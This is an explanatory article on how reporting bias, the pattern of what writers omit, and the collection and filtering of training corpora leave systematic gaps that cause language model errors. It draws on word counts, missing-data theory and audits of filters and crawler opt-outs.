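# Reporting bias and systematic gaps in training text as a cause of language model errors

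## What training text leaves out, and why the pattern of omission matters

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the pretraining corpus, to predict each word from the words before it. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage fluently. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

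Base models and assistants both sometimes produce plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word in this sense in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and distinguish hallucinations from other errors, such as bad spelling.

Kalai and colleagues list false statements in training text as only one of several factors in language model errors, and they argue that a base model would still make errors if its corpus contained none. The web does hold plenty of mistakes and conspiracy theories, and models repeat some of them, which is the familiar "garbage in, garbage out" explanation.

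Gaps in a corpus can also cause errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes noise and misinformation, which give a model wrong facts to repeat, from incomplete coverage, which leaves it to guess at facts missing from its training text. Deleting every false sentence from a corpus would therefore not supply the facts that it omits.

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen or hold true and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) challenged the assumption, then common in research on extracting knowledge from text, that how often something is mentioned in text reflects how often it occurs. In a standard example, repeated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear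 in text than "people breathe", because people rarely mention something everyone does.

### From web pages to probabilities

Few developers document their corpora in detail. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), so readers can follow the text from download to training.

Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that crawlers have saved. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents, the latest from the end of 2024. Their software extracted the readable text and blocked spam and adult sites. It threw out documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and every document that a language classifier did not label as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion.

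The developers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and chose how much to take from each. They raised the share of science and software pages far above its natural level. They also repeated good pages and dropped poor ones. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The final mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 76% came from Common Crawl, and most of the rest was academic papers and computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

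Training turns the frequencies in this mixture into probabilities. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then records a penalty of −log *m*, where *m* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is larger when that probability is lower. The program adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the whole corpus.

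That average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If "green" follows "The banana was" in 82 of every 100 cases where a colour comes next, the model scores best by giving "green" 82% of the probability it assigns to colours. The penalty depends only on what people wrote, not on the actual colours of bananas. In practice the match is approximate, because the same opening seldom appears many times in the text and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

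### Where content drops out

Some content never gets written down. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people cooperating in a conversation give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Kamath and colleagues apply this to picture captions. Someone describing a boy throwing a ball will not add that the ball will come down. People do the same in most writing. Other things go unwritten because nobody who writes was there, or because nobody thought them worth recording, as with most of what happens in a small village.

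Other content is written down but never crawled. Crawlers cannot reach private letters and company files. Many publishers charge for access, and site owners can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. The crawler that collected academic papers for *Olmo 3* obeyed those files and did not bypass paywalls. It also concentrated on academic sites, which is sensible for finding papers but makes the collection a poor sample of documents in general.

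Developers also discard some of the text they collect. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a web filter that keeps only pages it can confidently identify as English or Chinese. If people have recorded a local custom or a minor politician's career only in Swahili, that filter removes the record, however accurate it is. Filters can also exclude documents because of their form. From its collection of academic papers, the Olmo team removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Together with some other checks, this reduced the collection from 148 million documents to 108 million. Such rules remove a lot of unreadable text, but they may also remove statistical yearbooks.

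Removing duplicates also alters frequencies. Exact copies made up 67% of the filtered web pages in the Olmo pool. A news story that a thousand sites copied word for word would shrink to a single document, while a fact that a thousand people each stated in their own words would keep all its mentions. So the frequencies a model learns differ from those of the web, whether or not the web matches the world.

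For most models, nobody outside the company can say which gaps in the training text come from writers and which come from filtering. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the public documentation of 41 model releases. Only two disclosed the mix of languages in the corpus to the standard the audit required, and only three disclosed the mix of subject areas. The standard was strict, and partial information could earn no credit.

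### Random and systematic gaps

Statisticians sort missing data by the reason it is missing. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, explain the three classes with the example of sentences that lack a translation:

- *Missing completely at random*: the absence has nothing to do with the missing translation or with anything else about the sentence, as when a fault wipes out pages by chance.
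- *Missing at random*: the absence depends on something that is still on record, as when translators skip difficult sentences but the originals survive.
- *Missing not at random*: the absence depends on the missing item itself, as when someone deletes a finished translation because of what it says.

The labels are confusing, since data "missing at random" can follow a strong pattern. The distinction is whether the analyst can still observe what the pattern depends on. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2018) gives the example of hospitals that sometimes delete patients' smoking status. An analyst can correct for the deletions if they depend only on information that remains in the files, such as age. But if they depend on whether the patient smoked, the true figures generally can't be recovered from the files alone.

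Random gaps in a corpus arise by chance from which texts the developers sampled, and they shrink as the sample grows. Reporting bias produces systematic gaps, which depend on what the omitted content is, so more text of the same kind does not fill them. In the worst cases the content is missing not at random, meaning that its value affects whether writers report it. For example, a writer leaves out the colour of a banana because it is yellow.

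### How true sentences add up to a false picture

A short formula shows the effect. Let *p(x)* be the share of cases in the world that are of kind *x*, and let *r(x)* be the reporting rate, the probability that someone writes down a case of that kind. Then

share of *x* in text = *p(x)* *r(x)* / Σ *p(y)* *r(y)*,

where the sum runs over all the kinds *y*, including *x*. To allow for collection and filtering as well, one multiplies *r(x)* by the probability that a text mentioning *x* gets into the crawl and survives the filters.

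Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. For every 1,000 bananas that people write about, the text then contains the following:

| Colour | Bananas | Reporting rate | Mentions of colour | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 900 | 1% | 9 | 18% |
| Green | 100 | 40% | 40 | 82% |

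All 49 mentions are true, but a reader who took them as a fair sample would conclude that about four in five bananas are green. The numbers are made up, but Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is in fact a more likely phrase in text than "yellow banana".

Gathering more text does not help. With 49 mentions, chance alone would typically move the green share up or down by five or six percentage points. With 49,000 mentions, it would move the share by less than a fifth of a point, but the estimate would stay near 82% when the right answer is 10%.

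The text distorts the shares of green and yellow bananas because the two reporting rates differ, not because they are low. If writers mentioned the colour of only one banana in a thousand, whether green or yellow, *r* would cancel out of the formula and the text would show the true shares. In the example, writers are 40 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one, so the true odds of green to yellow, 1 to 9, become 40 to 9 in the text.

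If someone knew the reporting rates, they could divide the counts of colour words by them to recover the true proportions. But the rates cannot be worked out from the counts alone, because a world in which 82% of bananas really were green, and in which writers mentioned both colours equally often, would produce the same proportions in the text. Telling the two worlds apart requires information from another source.

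*How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence measure?* (2026) traces the mathematics of this kind of distortion to work by Ronald Fisher in 1934 and C. R. Rao in 1965. It notes that an analyst who doesn't know how a sample arose will typically get inconsistent estimates, which need not approach the true value however large the sample gets.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by about 4 points. At one stage the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample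 of ten people would have been.

Bradley and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

Here *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the size of the sample. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much people's answers vary, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. A larger sample reduces only the middle factor, which comes close to zero only when the survey has reached nearly everybody. A corpus cannot reach that coverage, because most yellow bananas are never written about. The survey researchers also had official records to check against, which seldom exist for the facts in a corpus.

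### Three kinds of error

Gaps in training text can lead a model to say false things in at least three ways, which are worth distinguishing because each requires different evidence.

One such error is a misjudged frequency, as when the training text mentions both yellow and green bananas but the model gets the proportions wrong. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, tested for this type of error by having models fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager". About half of all teenagers are girls in any year, but sources such as Wikipedia may well contain less about women in earlier periods, and McMilin expected models to learn that pattern. The gender of the models' pronouns did correlate with the date, and model size made little difference. Selective text is a plausible explanation, though McMilin could not inspect the training data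 of most of the models.

A model may also fill in a missing fact with a guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three widely used chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and all three were wrong but believable for a computer scientist. A model trained on many thousands of dissertation titles can produce a plausible one whether or not it has retained the real one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate of base models to the share of factual statements in the training data that state a fact found there exactly once. They call this share the singleton rate, also known as the monofact rate.

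In the last case, the model overlooks an unstated condition. People who write that an egg takes ten minutes to hard-boil assume that the cook is not at high altitude. In El Alto, Bolivia, more than 4,000 metres above sea level, water boils at about 86 °C and eggs need longer. A model that gives a cook there the usual ten minutes is repeating advice that was correct for nearly everyone who wrote it. The model may give the right boiling point if asked, but fail to apply it to eggs because few recipes connect the two.

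### Whether a model can correct for the gaps

These errors are not inevitable. The banana calculation uses only counts of colour words, but training text contains other clues. An encyclopaedia may include the fact that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, and people describe paint and raincoats as "banana yellow". A model that combines such clues could get the colour right despite the counts, but whether it does so is an empirical question.

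Early results are mixed on whether language models can overcome reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate the bias in their training text, but the results for much larger models suggested that they can overcome some forms of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) examines likely and unlikely events and reaches a more guarded conclusion, that models overcome the bias only to some extent.

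If writers never stated what already follows from their earlier sentences, a model could infer what they take as implied from what they leave out. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves a result of this kind for idealised writers who avoid all redundancy. Real writers, however, repeat important points and spell out conclusions that readers could have drawn themselves. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tested the idea on real text and found that the predicted relationship was somewhat informative but worked better in reverse. Sentences that followed from the earlier text tended to be more likely, not less.

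## Corpus counts: what people write too rarely or too often

Measuring reporting bias requires knowing how often a phrase occurs in text and how common the thing it describes is in the world. Phrases are easy to count, but few everyday facts have official statistics, so Gordon and Van Durme did not try to estimate how widespread the bias is. They chose examples in which the truth is on record or is common knowledge, such as whether people have spleens.

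They were concerned with programs that collect general knowledge from text and treat repetition as a sign of truth. One such program, Knext, parses sentences and turns them into general claims. In 327 cases it derived the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and in 126 cases the reverse, so the true claim was the more frequent one. But in an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims, repetition had helped very little. People rated claims found at least twice above those found once, and further repetitions made almost no difference.

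Gordon and Van Durme also describe a mistake by Cyc, a large database of common knowledge that people had mostly entered by hand. Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its entries, which could all have been correct, included only famous people from that period.

### Spleens, murders and plane crashes

Gordon and Van Durme took their counts from Google's Web 1T data, which lists how often short sequences of words (n-grams) occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Where possible, they compared these counts with 73 million distinct Knext claims from news, books, blogs, Wikipedia and other sources. The table gives some of the web counts. For body parts, they counted how often the part's name followed "his", "her", "my" or "your".

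| More frequent | Count | Less frequent | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye(s) | 18,455,030 | spleen | 47,216 | 391 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | exhaled | 168,985 | 5.8 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |

Nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen, so the first ratio almost entirely reflects what people choose to write about. The gap is even larger in Knext, which derived the claim that a person may have eyes about 935,000 times, but a spleen only 1,568 times.

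The race counts are a useful example because we can work out the true proportion by logic. A race usually has at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race". Neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race" together occur only 22,512 times, so embarrassment about losing can't be the whole explanation. Likewise, "won the academy award" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" only 4,551 times, although there are more nominees than winners.

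The comparison of murder with breathing is famous but less reliable. In the Knext data the order reverses, with 41,215 claims about breathing and 16,890 about murder, partly because the program discards claims about murder that lack a victim. A raw count of "murdered" presumably also includes phrases like "the murdered man", while someone describing breath may write "breathing" or "took a breath". The ratio of 3.9 is therefore a poor measurement. Still, people breathe many thousands of times a day and very few ever commit murder, so no reasonable way of counting would bring the proportions in text close to the real ones.

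Gordon and Van Durme had official American crash figures for 2006. The last column below divides their web counts by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Mile for mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but web pages mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The last column measures attention rather than a strict reporting rate, because thousands of pages may describe the same disaster and the web also covers crashes from other years, other countries and films.

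News coverage of death follows a similar pattern. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. According to a summary by Media Cloud (2025), which supplied the news data, heart disease, cancer and diabetes get only a fraction of the attention given to more dramatic causes.

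### Obvious things and dull things

Gordon and Van Durme attribute these distortions to two habits. People leave out what their audience already knows or can work out, as Grice's maxim of quantity recommends, and they prefer to write about subjects that interest people. The maxim explains why few people write that somebody breathed, but it cannot explain why they mention eyes more often than spleens, because it is equally obvious that people have both. The second habit explains this difference, since eyes come up more often in the things people like to write about.

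From these two habits they developed five hypotheses:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. They mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but not a man with two legs or a yellow pencil. They also omit certain consequences, so a person who says "I paid for the book" won't add "and then I owned it".
2. People report what they value even when it is unsurprising. News of a forest fire in California includes the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed.
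3. People leave out trivial things even when they are unusual. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone would report it.
4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages give too much space to sport, and a tabloid exaggerates the frequency of different events from a financial newspaper.
5. Some knowledge that readers need hardly ever appears in writing, because people are born with it, learn it by handling things, or acquire it as part of learning to speak. Examples are that an object cannot be in two places at once and that someone who dies is then dead.

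These tendencies can have opposite effects. People mention brown hair when describing someone even though it is common, and "brown hair" appears more often than "red hair" in the web data (594,997 times versus 382,989). But red hair is far rarer among people than it is in these counts.

Gordon and Van Durme supported the hypotheses with examples but did not test them. *Remarkable Features* (Bergey, 2023) examined the role of expectation on a larger scale, using pairs of concrete adjectives and nouns from recordings of American families at home and informal conversations between British adults. People were asked questions such as how common it is for a cow to be brown. Across 4,779 pairs, the features that speakers mentioned were mostly atypical, with ratings centred near "sometimes" on a scale from "never" to "always". Parents mentioned typical features somewhat more often to younger children,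 but mostly mentioned atypical ones to children of every age.

Part of this result would arise even without reporting bias. Shirts come in many colours, so any colour a speaker mentions will be true of only a minority of shirts. An experiment can rule out this explanation by controlling what speakers see. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, showed 43 Dutch-speaking students sets of six objects and asked them to identify one for a listener. The object was always the only one of its type, so "the tomato" would have been enough. Speakers still named the colour more often the less typical it was for the object, which is direct evidence that the reporting rate depends on the value reported. In a second experiment, the effect was strongest for objects with simple shapes, which people rely more on colour to recognise.

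People do sometimes write down the obvious, though much less often than its frequency in the world would suggest. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* searched six collections of text for sentences that already followed from the five before them. By a rough calculation, writers who strictly avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. The actual share ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news stories. These figures are probably underestimates, because a sentence counted only if two automatic classifiers and a human check all agreed. In one example, a restaurant reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

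### Facts that text gives away indirectly

Text may imply a fact that nobody states outright. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that a person has two legs, and someone who writes "I forgot the money to buy groceries" assumes that people use money to buy groceries. Linguists call such a background assumption a presupposition, and Gordon and Van Durme suggest that programs could collect knowledge from presuppositions.

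Writers also reveal what is normal when they mention exceptions. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" signals that the writer expected the glass to break, which suggests that dropped glasses often do. Similarly, there would be little reason to write "The tree had no branches" if trees didn't normally have them. Other sentences reveal less, such as "Molly handed me a blue pencil", which suggests that pencils are not always blue but gives no hint that many are yellow.

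A program can use omissions as evidence if it accounts for what writers tend to leave out. Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University on facts that usually go together. If an article calls someone a Canadian citizen and does not mention a birthplace, the person was probably born in Canada, because a writer would probably mention it if the person were an "Egyptian-born Canadian". A program that counted only explicit statements would find few native-born Canadians and a surprising number born elsewhere.

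A year before the paper on reporting bias, Gordon and Schubert, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, had tried to recover one kind of unstated fact, how often people normally do things. They reasoned that "Bob hasn't slept in two days" is worth saying only because people usually sleep more often than that, while nobody would bother to report that Bob hadn't slept in two hours. Their program searched news, books, blogs and Wikipedia for three kinds of clue:

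- complaints about a gap, which suggest that people do the thing at least that often;
- mentions of the last or next occasion, which suggest that they do it at most that often, since a person who showers daily would not say "I took a shower last year";
- explicit frequencies, such as "his daily bread".

The program then chose a frequency between hourly and yearly, with a rule that partly corrected for exaggerations like "I hadn't slept in weeks".

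Two judges rated 200 of the resulting claims from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning towards agreement and unsure. For comparison, they also rated 100 claims that assigned "daily" to every activity, which averaged 3.06 and 3.51. These claims came from a broader set of activities, so the comparison is loose. The judges also thought that about 30 of 100 activities the program had classed as not regular could reasonably be regular. The method recovered real information about everyday life from sentences that never stated it, but not very accurately.

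Indirect clues are also biased. Gordon and Van Durme note that even passing references favour dramatic events, with many more mentions of a "plane that crashed" than of a "plane that landed". Indirect clues also depend on someone having a reason to write the sentence, and far more people complain about their legs than mention their spleens.

### Colours in books and in Wikipedia

The 2013 examples were a few striking cases. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) compared colour ratings with word counts more systematically. They asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and turned the ratings into proportions. Then they counted how often each colour word came directly before each object's name in Google Books and Wikipedia.

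In Google Books, "green banana" appeared about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". The table summarises the results for all the objects. "Colour named" is the percentage of an object's mentions that come directly after a colour word. "Top colour matches" is the percentage of objects whose most frequent colour word was also the colour that people rated as most common.

| Objects | Colour named, Google Books | Colour named, Wikipedia | Top colour matches, Google Books | Top colour matches, Wikipedia |
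|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour (carrot) | 5.6% | 1.5% | 44% | 25% |
| A few typical colours (apple) | 9.7% | 1.9% | 30% | 24% |
| Any colour (car) | 20.3% | 3.0% | 34% | 19% |

Writers name a colour least often when the object has only one likely colour, as the maxim of quantity predicts. The matching figures show that they also name some colours more readily than others. Even among objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour word in Google Books was right less than half the time. Picking one of the 11 colours at random would be right only about 9% of the time, so the text is still useful despite the distortion. The two sources also differ greatly, which fits the hypothesis that reporting bias varies by genre.

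Paik and colleagues expected the text to be least accurate for objects with one typical colour, but their evidence for this is mixed. When they ranked all 11 colours by frequency, the correlation between Google Books and human ratings was 0.42 for those objects, 0.47 for objects with a few colours and 0.44 for objects of any colour. The correlation varied far more between individual objects than between these groups. For a carrot, most of the ranking also concerns colours that carrots almost never have.

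Both the word counts and the human ratings are rough measurements. Counting adjacent words misses sentences such as "the carrot was orange", and Paik and colleagues acknowledge that catching these would require a program that analyses grammar. The human ratings record people's judgments rather than a survey of actual objects. Lemons are rated only 73% yellow, probably because the rating scale gives some weight to every colour a person selects.

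### Counting in the text that models learn from

Google's 2006 web data is not the training text of any current model. Researchers can now search some actual training corpora with tools such as the one introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024). This tool can count words, phrases, and cases where two terms appear within 1,000 tokens of each other, according to *Counting Clues* (2025). Its index of Dolma, an open corpus, covers 3.4 billion documents and 2.6 trillion tokens.

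No one seems to have published a repeat of the spleen and crash counts on these corpora. Researchers have instead counted mentions of places and groups of people. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) searched 3.5 million samples from the Pile, another open corpus, and found 15 million mentions of country names. A country's mentions correlated with its population at 0.52, so population accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in English captions for web images. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest. These counts indicate where facts are likely to be missing, though no one would expect mentions to match population exactly.

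*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often training text mentions a disease within 100 words of a term for a racial group, then compared this with the disease's prevalence in that group according to health records. The text under-represented Hispanic people for nearly all the diseases examined, especially tuberculosis, despite its high prevalence among them.

Such figures use co-occurrence as a stand-in for a stated connection, but two terms can appear close together without the text connecting them. The figures also depend on the span of text searched. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that counting over whole documents gave slightly inflated figures compared with counting over the shorter sequences that a model actually received in training. Sometimes the searchable corpus also differs from the model's training data. *Who Put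 the I in AI?* (2026) uses Dolma to estimate phrase frequencies for the model OLMo 2, but cautions that OLMo 2 was trained on a different mixture.

Even an exact count of the right corpus would not measure the text's effect on a model. Kamath and colleagues give a reason why a model trained on captioned images can cope with yellow bananas even if few captions mention them. Colour words are frequent in captions ("black" alone appears in 3.2% of those in one large collection), and a colour looks much the same on different objects, such as black shoes and a black horse, so a model can learn "yellow" and "banana" separately.

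The distorted frequencies are the correct ones for some purposes. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a program for analysing grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not how often cats meow. A language model that assigns a higher probability to "green banana" than to "yellow banana" accurately reflects what people write. It makes an error only if it also answers "green" when someone asks what colour ripe bananas are.

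## Audits of collection and filtering: whose text and which facts are removed

Researchers can directly measure what a filter removes by running it on text whose origin they know and counting the losses. This reveals gaps in the data, but finding out whether those gaps change a model's answers requires training or testing a model, which few auditors have done.

### From crawl to corpus

Developers vary the order and the details, but most pipelines include five steps:

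1. *Crawling.* A program follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compared Common Crawl's archives for July to September 2026 with national registers of web domains. The archives held pages from 13% of registered German domains and 24% of Slovak ones. Many registered domains host no real website, but the gap is not only empty addresses. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 answered a request and only 2,254 were in the archives.
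2. *Language identification.* A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, say, and the pipeline drops pages below a threshold. The threshold was 0.5 for Meta's LLaMA and 0.99 for C4, an older corpus. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found that classifiers gave low scores to pages in two languages and to English pages full of product names or foreign place names.
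3. *Quality filtering.* Some developers use fixed rules, like the Olmo team's limits on length, repetition and symbols. Those for DeepMind's model Gopher also require common words such as "the" and "of", so they tend to drop price lists and picture captions. Other developers train a classifier to score how closely a page resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia.
4. *Toxicity filtering.* The simplest version deletes every page that contains a word from a list, whether the page is abusive or discusses abuse. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite earlier research showing that such lists disproportionately remove text by and about minority groups.
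5. *Deduplication.* The effect on frequencies depends on where the program looks for copies. The developers of FineWeb, a large open corpus, removed duplicates only within each crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state and public media in it, and calculated that removing duplicates across all crawls would leave 58 million.

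Developers have good reasons to filter. Gururangan and colleagues note that much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate such as privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. A model trained on that material learns to produce it, and the training costs money. When Lucy and colleagues read a sample of low-scoring pages, many were lists of products and their specifications, with little prose to learn from. They also note that some site owners would rather not have their work in a training corpus. However, both teams cite an experiment by Gao in which aggressive quality filtering made models worse at some tasks.

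### Whose writing the quality filters reject

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 from its published description. They trained a classifier to distinguish 240 million words of reference text from 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl pages. The reference text came in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. The classifier scores a new document's quality as the probability that it belongs with the reference text.

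They then scored 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this purpose because they are all the same kind of writing, while census and education records describe the places they come from. Across 968 schools with usable records, each of the following went with a score about one percentage point higher, with the other factors held constant:

- a county population 14 percentage points more urban;
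- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree;
- home values twice as high;
- a school four times as large.

These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The students' choice of topic mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points. A corpus filtered this way would over-represent national politics and under-represent everyday life, which people already write about too little.

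The filter's scores did not track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores of 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets with those of 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference. A filter of this kind would therefore do little to remove false statements from news. The scores did not track literary merit either, since Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

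Lucy and colleagues extended the approach to 10.3 million websites and ten filters. They looked for sites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from it, and ran the filters on another page from the same site. The table gives the groups that lost the largest and smallest shares of their pages under the Gopher rules.

| Grouped by | Most removed | Share removed | Least removed | Share removed |
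|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Fashion | 47% | Law | 19% |
| Occupation | Jewellery designer | 42% | Counsellor | 16% |
| Region | Eastern Asia | 31% | Northern Europe | 26% |

Topic and occupation made more difference than region. People who work with images lost many pages, probably because their sites contain little running text.

Classifiers produced a different pattern. When Lucy and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a filter like GPT-3's, they removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they kept only the top tenth, they retained 38% of news correspondents' pages and 34% of historians'. The choice of reference text explains much of this pattern, because a classifier trained to recognise news and encyclopaedia articles gives high scores to pages written in that style.

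Lucy and colleagues found that location affected which pages were removed most strongly in language identification. One widely used classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a first test for English. Pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. They found no significant link between the scores and a country's wealth.

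Neither team trained a model on the filtered text, so these audits show gaps in the text but don't measure their effect on a model. A model might make more errors about damp and faulty wiring because a filter removed the home inspectors' pages, or it might learn the same facts from building manuals.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

Site owners can also use robots.txt to keep their text out of a corpus. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) audited 14,000 domains that supply training text and found that such restrictions rose steeply between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, they covered at least 5% of all text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

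These refusals create a systematic gap, because reliable publishers refuse more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings by an independent media monitor. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. If crawlers obey these files and developers do not compensate, the exclusions alone will make the remaining news less accurate on average.

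Li and colleagues found a related shift in FineWeb's English pages. They divided state and public media into outlets whose governments control what they publish and independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the pages from state and public media in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose most sharply after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers opting out. They applied 2025 labels to every year, although Voice of America's parent agency had only just been relabelled "controlled". With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%. State and public media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the shift matters mainly for topics that few other sources cover.

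Some websites opt out of AI training through default settings that their publishers did not choose. Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs were default settings of a web platform or hosting company. One company's default can therefore remove thousands of small shops' websites from a corpus.

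Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving those sites out reduced the corpus by 8%. The models averaged 42.5% on ten general tests with the sites and 42.8% without them. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%.

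Republication probably explains why so little changed, since a fact stays in a corpus as long as any page that states it remains. After the filtering, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched a *New York Times* article fell by only about a quarter, because other sites had copied the text.

Leaving out opted-out sites reduced specialised knowledge more. Fan and colleagues trained a model for longer without these sites, then added medical sites back near the end of training. Its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science claims. Adding news sites or mathematics and science sites instead changed these scores less. On 1,000 questions about *New York Times* articles, the model trained without opted-out sites scored 27.5% and the one trained with them scored 28.9%, a difference small enough to be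 due to chance. The model trained without opted-out sites also reproduced less copyrighted text word for word, which is one purpose of respecting opt-outs. Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the same effects.

Older corpora contain many pages whose owners have since opted out, because Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it crawls a page. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, also applied current opt-outs to old pages, which removed more English text than text in other languages.

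### Languages with little text

FineWeb contains over 15 trillion tokens of English. Its companion corpus for other languages has a little over 3 trillion words, spread across 1,868 combinations of language and script. Facts recorded mainly in a smaller language therefore have few chances to enter a model's training text.

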